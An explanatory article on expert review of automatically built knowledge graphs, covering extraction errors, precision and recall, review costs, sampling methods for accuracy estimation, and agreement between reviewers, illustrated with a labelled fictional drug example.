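# Expert review of automatically built knowledge graphs: when it catches errors and bias, and when it fails

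## What is a machine-built knowledge graph, and what does its reviewer do?

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a labelled link between two things. For example, "aspirin treats headache" becomes a link from aspirin to headache with the label *treats*. Web search and medical question answering use these graphs because software can follow links between facts more easily than it can process prose. Google's Freebase held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million things when it stopped taking edits in 2015, according to *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016).

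Software now builds most large knowledge graphs. It pulls facts from text, a step called extraction, and *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that the software is increasingly a large language model. Because the software makes mistakes, the builders often ask for expert review, in which someone who knows the field, such as a doctor, chemist or historian, accepts, rejects or corrects the extracted facts.

The things in a knowledge graph, such as drugs, people and places, are its entities, and the labelled links between them are relations. A triple is one fact written as subject, relation, object, such as (aspirin, treats, headache). The ontology lists and defines the entity types and relations that the graph may use. It usually also fixes what each relation can connect, so that *treats* must run from a drug to a disease or symptom. The field uses these terms more loosely. For example, *Evaluating Knowledge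 Graphs with Hybrid Intelligence* (Tsaneva, 2023) adopts a definition by Hogan and colleagues that is broad enough to count an ontology as a knowledge graph too.

### Three sentences through the pipeline

Here is a short passage about a drug that does not exist:

> Darvexin treats RA, but only in adults with normal kidney function. It can cause nausea, headache and PE, and fluconazole raises its level in the blood. Doctors should not prescribe it during pregnancy or alongside warfarin or aspirin.

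RA is rheumatoid arthritis and PE is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Fluconazole is a real antifungal drug. Careful readers would find eight facts in these sentences. Once the readers agree on them, the eight facts form a gold standard, which is a set of triples with agreed labels used to score a machine or a reviewer.

The software first finds names, such as "darvexin", "RA" and "nausea", and works out that "it" means darvexin. The software then decides which real thing each name refers to, a step called entity linking. It correctly links "RA" to rheumatoid arthritis but wrongly links "PE" to pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which has the same abbreviation as the intended term.

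Then the software extracts relations by deciding, for each pair of entities, whether the text connects them and how. Language models now often do all of this in a single pass, but they still make the same decisions. Suppose this produces nine triples. Two of them, (darvexin, must not be used in, pregnancy) and (darvexin, unsuitable for, pregnant women), express the same fact in different words, so a merging step combines them, leaving eight.

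In the last step, the software checks the eight triples against the ontology, which requires the relation "must not be used in" to start from a drug. The triple (rheumatoid arthritis, must not be used in, pregnancy) starts from a disease, so the software rejects it. The other seven triples go into the graph.

| Fact in the passage | Triple in the graph | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Darvexin treats rheumatoid arthritis, in adults with normal kidney function | darvexin, treats, rheumatoid arthritis | Lost qualifier |
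| Darvexin can cause nausea | darvexin, causes, nausea | Correct |
| Darvexin can cause headache | darvexin, causes, headache | Correct |
| Darvexin can cause pulmonary embolism | darvexin, causes, pleural effusion | Wrong entity |
| Fluconazole raises the level of darvexin | darvexin, raises level of, fluconazole | Reversed relation |
| Darvexin must not be used in pregnancy | darvexin, must not be used in, pregnancy | Correct |
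| Darvexin must not be combined with warfarin | none | Missing fact |
| Darvexin must not be combined with aspirin | none | Missing fact |
| none | darvexin, treats, gout | Invented fact |

The ontology check caught one error and missed four. According to *TRIAGE*, such checks find relations that connect the wrong types of thing, clashes between types, and logical inconsistencies. The four wrong triples it missed break no rule, because pleural effusion and pulmonary embolism are both diseases, and darvexin and fluconazole are both drugs.

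A real pipeline follows the same steps at a larger scale. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, ran three language models over 1,905 passages from Chinese diabetes guidelines and got 95,538 raw triples. Merging exact duplicates within each guideline only reduced this to 94,987. Several rounds of expert review and normalisation, in which people confirmed synonyms and corrected the type rules, then cut it to 15,636. The team reports the effects of review and normalisation together, so we can't tell from the drop how many errors the experts caught.

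### What goes wrong, and how often

Hu and colleagues also report that experts labelled 1,888 triples that three models had extracted from a newer edition of the guideline. The experts found 859 wrong and sorted these by type of error.

Factual errors, where the triple contradicts the source passage or has no support in it, made up 58.2%. The gout triple is one of these. Entity errors made up 21.1% and included names cut off at the wrong point, terms that were too broad or too narrow, and mix-ups like the one over PE. The relation was imprecise in 10.8% and reversed in 3.3%. The remaining 6.6% omitted a condition, so a guideline's recommendation for one stage of disease or one group of patients became a recommendation for everybody. Hu and colleagues single out this small class as a possible source of substantial clinical risk, which seems right. The triple (Darvexin, treats, rheumatoid arthritis)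 looks correct to anyone who has not read the passage, but it is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys.

The format makes this loss likely, because a bare triple has no place for a condition such as "only if". Some graphs, such as Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's public fact database, let a statement carry qualifiers, such as the start date of a term in office.

The ontology check does little to catch false facts. From the same labels, Hu and colleagues estimate that only 47.6% of the triples that conformed best to the ontology were correct. Triples that conformed better were more likely to be true, but the mix of errors in the top group was close to that in the next group down, so the check did little to filter out any particular kind of error.

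Other error counts are much lower. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted while researching 100 open-ended questions, and classed 2.4% as anomalous. Some of the gap must come from the material, since clinical guidelines are dense and full of conditions. Some probably comes from how errors were defined. That analysis counted relations that the evidence did not directly state, triples with no grounding at all, and relations with a distorted direction or meaning, but had no separate category for a wrong entity or a lost condition. An error rate for language model extraction therefore means little without a definition of error. The medical sample was also stratified, so 859 out of 1,888 is not the error rate of a whole graph.

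Smaller studies give examples of specific errors. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 errors, including *contains* in place of *part of*, and Salzburg stored as a notable work of Mozart instead of his birthplace. *KGCQual* (2026) also reports undetected negation. In the darvexin passage, dropping the "not" from the third sentence would turn a warning into a recommendation.

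Missing facts need separate treatment because there is no triple to label. Hu and colleagues' five kinds cover only triples that exist. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) can count missing triples as a separate class because it compares the machine's graph with a gold standard. Facts often go missing for mundane reasons. In the *Frugal* study, the software cut texts off at 512 characters, which sometimes removed the relevant sentence, and the model rarely got uncommon relations right.

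In *LLMs as Knowledge Graph Refiners*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people evaluate model-built graphs, grouped the factual inconsistencies into types, and used examples of those types to train a language model, GraphRefine, to repair graphs. It goes through a draft graph triple by triple and deletes, edits or rewrites where needed. In the darvexin example, deletion would suit the gout triple, and an edit could fix the wrong disease or the reversed drugs. The missing warfarin warning is harder to recover this way because there is no triple to repair.

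Kim and colleagues judge a triple by whether it agrees with its source text. A reviewer may also have to check whether the triple is true and whether its source is trustworthy. When Pellissier Tanon and colleagues looked for web pages to support Freebase's facts, they found that both the extractions and the facts were usually correct. But many of the pages were social network profiles or shopping reviews, which Wikidata's editors would not accept as references.

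### Precision, recall and F1

Two numbers describe how good the darvexin graph is. Precision is the share of triples in the graph that are correct: 3 of 7, or 43%. Recall is the share of the correct triples that the graph contains: 3 of 8, or 37.5%. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, put it as how clean the graph is and how much of the benchmark it recovers. (The "domain experts" in that paper's subtitle are language-model agents, not people.)

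F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for the example is 40%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a graph can't get a high F1 from precision or recall alone. A graph containing only the nausea triple would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%. Its F1 would be 22%, while the ordinary average would be 56%.

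All three numbers depend on how strictly the scorer marks the triples. If the scorer ignores the lost qualifier, four triples count as correct and F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.53, with no change in the graph. Bykampadi and colleagues scored one set of extracted triples in two ways. F1 was 0.156 when all three parts had to match exactly and 0.290 when near-matches were allowed. They also had people judge a sample of triples directly, because a gold standard can leave out true facts, and a correct triple is then marked wrong.

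A reviewer who can correct triples can improve the graph more than one who can only accept or reject them. Suppose the darvexin reviewer makes no mistakes. If they may only accept or reject, they remove four triples, which raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 37.5%, for an F1 of 0.55. If they may also correct triples, they can restore the kidney condition, change the disease and reverse the fluconazole triple. Recall then doubles to 75%, and F1 rises to 0.86. Kim and colleagues likewise report better graphs from their refiner than from methods that only delete. But the reviewer can add the last two facts only by reading the passage itself, because none of the seven triples mentions warfarin.

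Reviewers make mistakes too. Approving the pleural effusion triple would be a false acceptance, which lowers precision. Removing the headache triple would be a false rejection, which lowers recall.

### Where people enter

Tsaneva divides the work between software and people roughly as the example does. Software can find logical inconsistencies, but people have to find facts that are well formed and wrong, concepts that do not match how humans think, and disputed claims that the graph presents from one side only. Builders have put people in four different places to do this.

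One role is to review statements before they are published. When Google offered Freebase's contents to Wikidata, the Wikidata community judged the quality too low for a bulk import. For example, the city of Boston had the type "person". So Google's team built the Primary Sources Tool, which showed volunteers one statement at a time to approve or reject with a click. By January 2016, a little over a hundred users had made about 90,000 decisions, against more than 14 million uploaded statements. Checking takes human time, so with this few reviewers most statements stay unpublished.

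People can instead audit a random sample to estimate the quality of the whole. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked 250 facts in knowledge bases that they had extracted from language models' memory, without a source text, and found 99.2% correct. They calculated the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 250 independent checks and 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of ln(40)/500, or 8.6 percentage points, so the true precision is at least 90.6%. This kind of audit does not identify which of the unchecked facts are wrong.

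In a third arrangement, people review only the doubtful cases. In ZenCrowd, an entity-linking system that Tsaneva describes, software decides the links it scores with high confidence and sends the rest to crowd workers rather than experts. People therefore don't see the errors that the software makes with high confidence. In Hu and colleagues' test, all three extraction models produced the same 82 of the 859 wrong triples, so reviewers who saw only the triples on which the models disagreed would have missed all 82.

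Last, people can correct a graph that is already in use. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University, started gathering facts from the web in January 2010 and used the facts it had accepted to retrain its extractors. One bad pattern could therefore lead to more, and according to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), people occasionally corrected faulty patterns and statements. They did so sparingly, giving an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback per predicate (NELL's word for a category or relation) per month up to November 2014, according to slides by Tom Mitchell, who led the project.

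### What "bias" means here

Tsaneva links wrong and incomplete facts in a graph to bias in the systems that use it, but offers this as motivation for a research plan and does not test it. The word "bias" covers several separate faults. All of them are faults in the graph except automation bias, which is the reviewer's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

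A graph can contain a stereotyped or false claim about a group, such as the claim that women exaggerate pain. The error is in a single triple, so a person can locate it.

Error-rate disparity is the difference between groups in the share of triples about them that are wrong. If 5% of the triples about men's reactions to a drug are wrong and 15% of those about women's reactions are, the disparity is ten percentage points, even if no single triple is offensive or odd.

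A graph has coverage bias when it holds fewer facts about some groups or places than about others. For example, a graph with 1,000 triples on men's reactions and 200 on women's is biased in this way even if all 1,200 are correct.

An ontology can be biased before any facts are added, because the choice of types and relations determines what the graph can express. Freebase had a single relation for *parents*, while Wikidata had *father* and *mother*, and the team migrating Freebase to Wikidata chose between the two by the parent's gender. An ontology that offers only *father* and *mother* cannot correctly represent a parent who is neither, however carefully someone checks the triples.

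## How much does expert review cost?

To check a triple, a reviewer first works out which real thing it is about and then looks for evidence that the relation holds. The first step is necessary because names can be ambiguous, like "PE" in the darvexin passage. A reviewer can't check a triple about Michael Jordan's birthplace without knowing whether it refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist. Once the reviewer has settled this, further triples about the same man take less time.

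Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, turned this into a formula:

cost = (distinct entities × c1) + (triples × c2)

Here c1 is the average time to identify an entity, counting only the subjects of triples, and c2 is the average time to verify a relation. Gao and colleagues timed people checking a graph of films and television programmes and fitted c1 at 45 seconds and c2 at 25 seconds. All seven triples in the darvexin graph have the same subject, so checking them should take 45 + 7 × 25 = 220 seconds. Seven triples about seven different drugs would take 7 × (45 + 25) = 490 seconds, more than twice as long.

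The film test shows the same effect at a larger scale. Checking 174 triples covering 174 entities took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 triples covering only 24 entities took 1.4 hours. The formula gives 3.38 and 1.54 hours, though the paper prints 3.86 for the first, apparently an arithmetic slip. The fit is close, but the team used these same timings to set c1 and c2, so it is not an independent test.

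### Checking everything

Researchers have compared nine review workflows for the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, which holds about 41 million statements about roughly 10 million entities. At the film rates of 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to verify a statement, one person would need about 410,000 hours, or roughly 230 working years, to review the whole graph. Verifying the statements would take about 285,000 of those hours.

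Scientific claims probably take longer to check than facts about films. A reviewer can often confirm a film's release date from a single web page, but may have to read a paper to find out whether it supports a claim about an algorithm. Researchers still use the film rates for other subjects. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) applied them to sports facts and to general facts from Wikipedia. Many of the hours reported in this literature are therefore calculated with the formula rather than measured.

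Price estimates are even less reliable. Marchesin and colleagues assume that three experts check each triple and that each charges $5.71 per triple, a price they take from earlier work. At that rate, checking the Computer Science Knowledge Graph would cost about $700 million. But they also estimate that checking one set of 116 triples takes 1.45 hours, which would mean paying each expert about $457 an hour. This suggests that the price is too high for a quick check, or that a careful check would take longer than they estimate.

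Good software can reduce the work around the checking. In *Human-In-The-Loop Workflow for Neuro-Symbolic Scholarly Knowledge Organization*, John, Ghanmi and colleagues (2025) built a tool that helps researchers find papers, extracts facts with a language model and lets the researchers correct the results. Participants, who had also helped to design the tool, said that work that used to take them between four hours and two weeks now took about 25 minutes on average. These times cover the whole job, including the literature search, so they don't give a time per triple.

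### Estimating quality from a sample

Since nobody can check 41 million statements, builders audit a sample to estimate precision, which this literature usually calls accuracy. Simple random sampling gives every triple the same chance of selection, and the estimate is the share of sampled triples that are correct.

The estimate comes with a margin of error, which is half the width of the interval around it. Auditors commonly ask for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. This means that if they repeated the audit many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The usual formula for the number of triples is:

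n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the graph's precision, the share of its triples that are correct. Auditors need to label about 138 triples if 90% are correct, but about 384 if half are, because samples vary most when correct and incorrect triples are equally common. Since p isn't known in advance, Gao and colleagues draw triples in small batches, have people label them, recompute the estimate and its margin of error after each batch, and stop once the margin is small enough.

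The formula doesn't include the size of the graph. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, review time stayed nearly the same as the film graph grew from 26 million to 130 million triples, so an audit of a very large graph can take just an afternoon.

With simple random sampling, auditors must identify a new entity for nearly every triple. Two-stage cluster sampling avoids much of this work. Auditors first draw entities, each with probability proportional to its number of triples, and then draw at most a few triples from each chosen entity. They calculate the share of correct triples for each entity and average these shares.

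Weighting entities by their number of triples in the first stage keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose a graph has two entities, one with eight triples, of which six are correct, and one with two triples, both correct. Eight of the ten triples are correct, so the graph's precision is 80%. The auditors draw the first entity 80% of the time and find 75% of its triples correct on average. They draw the second 20% of the time and find 100% correct. Over many draws, the estimate averages 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%, which matches the graph's precision.

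Picking entities with equal probability and checking all their triples works much worse, because the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few entities with very many triples. Gao and colleagues abandoned this method for the film graph after five hours of checking, with the margin of error still too wide.

In the second stage, checking more triples per entity saves identification time, but triples about the same entity may be right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. Gao and colleagues found that about three to five per entity worked best. The time fell by 60% in the film test, but on a sample from NELL the estimated time fell only from 2.3 to 1.85 hours, and on one from YAGO, a general graph with 99% of its triples correct, it hardly changed.

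*KGEval* (2016), an earlier method by Ojha and Talukdar, tried to reduce the number of human judgements needed by using logical connections between triples to infer from checked triples whether unchecked ones were correct. In the paper's opening example, three judgements are enough to correctly estimate the precision of eight triples. On the YAGO sample, however, Gao and colleagues report that KGEval needed 204 judgements and 18 hours of computing, while two-stage sampling needed about 32 judgements and less than a second. KGEval's inferences can also be wrong, and it gives no margin of error to account for this.

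A newer method uses language models to reduce the number of checks people make. Marchesin and colleagues had four models guess whether each triple was correct, grouped the entities by these guesses, and had people check a sample from every group. When the triples within a group are similar in quality, a small sample gives a good estimate of the group's accuracy. The method cut the estimated checking time by 54% on the NELL sample and by 13% on one from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia.

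Bad guesses make this method less efficient but don't bias the estimate, because it is calculated only from the human labels. Using the guesses directly is riskier. One model's answers implied that 47% of the DBpedia triples were correct, when the true figure was 85%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and answered from memory, so newer ones that can look things up would probably do better.

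Graphs also grow, and an old audit provides little information about new triples. Gao and colleagues' cheapest solution keeps the old labels and samples only the additions, which saved up to 80% of the cost of starting again. But if the first sample was unrepresentative by chance, its error stays in the estimate for a long time. A second method, which gradually replaces old triples in the sample with new ones, costs more, but in a simulation it corrected a bad initial estimate after five to ten updates.

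### When thirty out of thirty are correct

The sample-size formula above comes from the Wald interval, which many textbooks teach:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In practice, p has to be the share of correct triples in the sample, which makes the formula unreliable when that share is close to 100%. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who draws 30 triples from a graph that is 90% correct and finds all 30 correct. Then 1 − p is zero, so the term after the ± is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The audit stops because the margin is below five points, and the auditor reports with apparent certainty that the graph is perfect, even though 10% of its triples are wrong.

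The chance of drawing 30 correct triples in a row from a graph that is 90% correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) reports that this happened in 7% of 1,000 simulated audits of the NELL sample, which is 91% correct. Less extreme samples also cause problems. With 53 correct out of 55, the Wald interval runs from 91.6% to 101.2%, which misses the true accuracy and extends past the maximum possible value of 100%.

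The Wilson interval fixes this by using the spread that each possible true precision would produce. It contains every precision for which the observed sample would not be too surprising. When all n triples are correct, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + 1.96²). For 30 out of 30, that is 30 / 33.84, or 88.65%. The interval runs from 88.65% to 100%, which includes the true 90%. Its margin is 5.7 points, so the audit continues.

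The general formula for the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The first part moves the centre of the interval away from 0% or 100%, and the last term under the square root keeps the width above zero. The Wilson interval can still exclude the true accuracy more often than it should when nearly all triples are correct. If the next five triples in the example were also correct, the audit would stop at 35 triples with a lower limit of 90.1%, just above the true accuracy.

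Marchesin and Silvello's 2025 paper replaces both with credible intervals. A 95% confidence interval describes how a method performs over many audits, but an auditor usually does only one. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, which is a starting assumption about which values are likely. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the auditor adds the number of correct triples to a and the number of wrong ones to b. The interval is the shortest range that holds 95% of the probability in the resulting distribution. Their algorithm, aHPD, tries three neutral priors and uses the one that gives the shortest interval.

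The table gives Marchesin and Silvello's average results for a five-point margin, with hours calculated from the film rates. FactBench is a test set that includes deliberately altered facts.

| Graph sample | Triples correct | Simple random, Wilson | Two-stage, Wilson | Two-stage, credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 99% | 41 triples, 0.76 h | 35 triples, 0.47 h | 31 triples, 0.41 h |
| NELL | 91% | 114 triples, 2.08 h | 129 triples, 1.62 h | 112 triples, 1.40 h |
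| DBpedia | 85% | 190 triples, 3.60 h | 234 triples, 2.69 h | 222 triples, 2.55 h |
| FactBench | 54% | 378 triples, 6.32 h | 257 triples, 3.11 h | 257 triples, 3.11 h |

On a synthetic graph of 101 million triples, 90% of them correct, estimating accuracy with a credible interval required checking about 106 triples, which took about one hour. Checking the whole graph at the same rates would take about 767,000 hours.

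However, credible intervals don't protect an auditor from a lucky sample. With 30 correct out of 30 and a prior that treats all values as equally likely, the interval runs from 90.8% to 100%. Its margin is 4.6 points, so the audit would stop there, with an interval that narrowly misses the true accuracy of 90%. Picking the shortest of three intervals can't help, since a shorter one would start even higher. Some of the saving over Wilson therefore comes from stopping earlier on samples like this one. A cautious auditor could set a minimum sample well above 30.

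In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found that people who check training data for machine learning mostly choose sample sizes without justification, and often choose small ones. They also strongly advise against using the Wald confidence interval.

If a team only needs to know whether a batch is good enough, Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The team checks a sample and rejects the batch if it finds more than a set number of errors. For example, it could check 59 triples and accept the batch only if all are correct. A batch with 5% errors would then pass less than 5% of the time. But a batch with 1% errors would fail 45% of the time, so practical plans use larger samples and allow a few errors. Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can require up to 50%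 fewer checks than estimating the error rate, with similar guarantees.

These margins cover only random sampling error and assume the reviewers' labels are correct. Suppose 90% of a graph's triples are correct and the reviewers' only mistake is to accept one in five of the wrong ones. The audit's accuracy estimate will then center on 92%, however large the sample.

### A recent audit by experts

In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) report how long experts actually took to audit GutBrainIE, a collection of research abstracts on the connection between the gut and the brain. Software had linked 11,184 mentions of diseases, bacteria, drugs and other entities to concepts in medical vocabularies. Experts checked 2,749 of these links in 797 minutes, just over 13 hours, and estimated that 91.5% of all the links were correct,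 with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. They counted a link as wrong if it led to the wrong concept or to one that was too general.

The experts took about 13 seconds per link when the name was the same as in the previous link, and about 25 seconds when it changed. At the film rates, this audit would have taken 32 hours. But the experts checked only entity linking, and their screen showed the abstract with the name highlighted beside the definition of the concept, so they had little to look up. These times may not apply to verifying a relation, such as one between a bacterium and a disease.

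Martinelli and colleagues grouped links by name and calculate that this saved 29% of the time compared with simple random sampling. That figure compares checking the same 2,749 links in two different orders, but a simple random sample could be much smaller. If 91.5% of links are correct, about 120 links are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, and checking them takes under an hour at 25 seconds each. The experts almost certainly checked far more links than this one accuracy estimate needed. Even if all the links for a name were always right or wrong together, about 120 names should be enough, and the experts went through 1,044.

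The extra checks did allow separate estimates for five groups of entity types. Links for microbes were 97.9% correct, and links for chemicals and genes were 85.1% correct. But the margins of error for the five groups ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points, and comparing groups reliably takes much larger samples than estimating overall accuracy.

### Measuring errors and removing them

Reviewing an audit sample measures the error rate but leaves almost all of the errors in place. If 90% of the statements in the Computer Science Knowledge Graph were correct, 4.1 million would be wrong. A sample of 138 statements would be enough to estimate that percentage well, but it would give reviewers only about 14 errors to correct.

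Removing errors costs far more because the work grows with the size of the graph. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* that reviewing facts one at a time can remove at most one error per fact reviewed. They had language models extract facts from 500 documents in a public benchmark. The most precise set, from Claude Sonnet 5, contained 7,349 facts that they could match to the benchmark, of which 3,468 were wrong. A reviewer with the budget to check a fifth of these facts could check 1,469, and would remove about 690 errors by picking them at random. Even if every fact picked were wrong, about 2,000 errors would remain.

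Correcting a shared entity can sometimes fix several facts at once. But in simulations on two larger graphs, Lin and colleagues found that adding reviews of entities, starting with doubtful ones that appear in many facts, left 3.1 and 4.0 percentage points more of the original errors than reviewing single facts. Ranking entities this way counts facts that correcting the entity alone can't repair. If a fact has both the wrong drug and the wrong relation, correcting the drug still leaves it wrong. Estimating the chance that a review would repair the whole fact avoided these extra errors. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, so real ones would leave more errors.

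Removing errors and measuring the error rate also require different samples. To remove errors, reviewers should check the triples they expect to be wrong, but Klie and colleagues warn that a sample chosen this way gives a biased estimate of the overall error rate. A team that wants to do both has to set aside part of the budget for reviewing triples drawn at random.

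## Do expert reviewers agree with one another?

An audit relies on its reviewers' labels, but a new graph has no set of correct labels to check them against. Teams therefore often give the same triples to two or more reviewers and compare their decisions. If one reviewer accepts a triple and another rejects it, at least one of them has usually made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reviewers are right, because two people can make the same mistake.

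### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of triples on which the reviewers make the same decision. When nearly all triples are correct, it will be high even if the reviewers pick their few rejections at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

According to *EmpiriGraph-Psy* (2026), chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

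Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 triples and make the same decision on 86. By chance alone, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The counts show why it is so low:

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 83 | 7 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 7 | 3 |

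The two reviewers each reject ten triples, but they both reject only three of the same ones. For a team that wants to find errors, this overlap matters far more than the 86% agreement rate.

Kappa can also mislead when reviewers reject almost nothing, because a handful of decisions then determines its value. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a language model's labels for the steps, and the links between steps, in records of AI agents' research. They agreed on 92.6% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.067. The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa called PABAK. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.72 in the earlier example. A table of counts can show whether the reviewers reject the same triples, but PABAK can't, because it is raw agreement on a different scale.

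Some teams grade triples instead of accepting or rejecting them. Ordinary kappa then treats an 8 and a 9 as complete disagreement, just like a 2 and a 9. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of the gap into account. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between triples:

ICC = variance between triples / (variance between triples + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)

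Suppose one reviewer grades three triples 2, 5 and 8, and another grades them 4, 7 and 10. The variance is 9 between triples and 2 between reviewers, with no residual variance. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the triples' share of the total, which is 9/11, or 0.82. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences in strictness and would give 1. A reported ICC therefore means little unless the paper names the version. The evaluation of DRAGON-AI, a tool that drafts ontology entries, used the ICC.

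The grading platform in *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) measures agreement between graders using weighted kappa, which is closely related to ordinary kappa and has the same weakness when the triples are all of similar quality. In the paper's example, three graders score four triples from 0 to 10 and differ by at most one point on three of them. One grader gives the fourth triple a 3 while the others rate it highly, and the weighted kappa drops to −0.32.

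### What reviewers achieve in practice

Published figures range from almost no agreement beyond chance to very strong agreement. *Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models* reports a kappa of 0.85 among three senior heart specialists. For *CS-KG 2.0*, a later version of the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, three senior researchers judged whether the literature supported each triple. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators the easier task of deciding whether a given passage supported a triple.

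Two other teams used pairs of experts. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, tested triples about cancer immunotherapy. Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Reception*, extracted relations from commentaries on the mystical hints of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi.

| Study | Triples judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
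|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 1,000 | 95–96% | 0.62–0.69 |
| *CS-KG 2.0* | 3,600 | – | 0.61 |
| Xie and colleagues, first round | 51 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Same triples, with written rules | 51 | 92% | 0.29 |
| New triples, with written rules | 100 | 94% | 0.54 |
| Miller and colleagues | 147 | – | 0.18 |

Groups of reviewers can have similar kappas but very different rates of disagreement. The computer science sample deliberately included 1,600 triples that the software's checks had discarded and 200 that the team had corrupted at random. A little under half of the sample was correct, so chance agreement was about 50%, and a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%. The climate annotators accepted more than nine in ten triples, so their chance agreement was higher, and they agreed on 95% of triples with a similar kappa.

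People also disagree at times when they annotate text without machine suggestions. Vollmar, Tirunagari and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset from a human-in-the-loop approach to identify functionally important protein residues*, had specialists in protein structure mark names in ten papers and assign each a type, such as "protein", "mutant" or "site". They agreed fully on 79.0% of 11,388 annotations. On the seven papers that two people had annotated completely, full agreement was 77.2%. With around twenty types to choose from, little of this agreement can be due to chance, but it is agreement about names rather than triples.

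Experts probably find it harder to agree on relations than on entities, since they have to agree on both entities before they can agree on the link between them. In *From literature to biodiversity data*, two experts annotated the traits of insects and other arthropods in five documents. Kappa ranged from about 0.35 to 0.8 for entities and was lower for relations. One expert marked 343 links between an animal and a trait, and the other marked 210.

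### When reviewers start from the machine's answer

People can agree well above chance and still be wrong. In *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, non-experts judged whether a case was more like an ill one or a healthy one. They were right 437 times out of 870, about as often as if they had guessed. Yet their agreement was 0.59, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

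Reviewers who work from the same machine suggestions can also share the machine's mistakes. In *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, Rak, Batista-Navarro and colleagues (2014) tested this kind of work using Argo, a workbench in which software annotates text and people correct it. Three professional database curators marked chemical names in 60 research abstracts. They annotated 30 from scratch and corrected the software's annotations in the other 30.

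Rak and colleagues measured agreement with F1, treating one set of annotations as the gold standard for another. They also compared each set with the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which lists the chemicals involved in the interactions each abstract describes.

| F1 for chemical names | From scratch | Correcting the software |
|---|---|---|
| Curators 1 and 2 | 76% | 57% |
| Curators 1 and 3 | 82% | 56% |
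| Curators 2 and 3 | 76% | 92% |
| Curator 1 and the software | 55% | 57% |
| Curator 2 and the software | 47% | 95% |
| Curator 3 and the software | 50% | 95% |
| Curator 1 and CTD | 44% | 43% |
| Curator 2 and CTD | 43% | 27% |
| Curator 3 and CTD | 46% | 25% |
| Software and CTD | 25% | 24% |

Curators 2 and 3 reached 92% agreement because both accepted nearly all of the software's suggestions. Rak and colleagues note that the two were mostly content with them. Curator 1 kept making corrections, and so appeared to disagree with the other curators.

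The comparison with CTD makes it unlikely that the suggestions were simply good. Everyone scores low on it, partly because the database leaves out chemicals that take no part in an interaction, and Rak and colleagues call the comparison approximate. But the scores of curators 2 and 3 fell almost to the software's level on the second set of abstracts. That set was probably no harder, because the scores of curator 1 and the software hardly changed. Curators 2 and 3 both worked on a database of chemicals, so they were specialists in the names they were checking.

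Three curators are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the study shows that agreement after machine suggestions is not evidence of accuracy. A team that looked only at agreement would have picked curators 2 and 3 as its most reliable reviewers.

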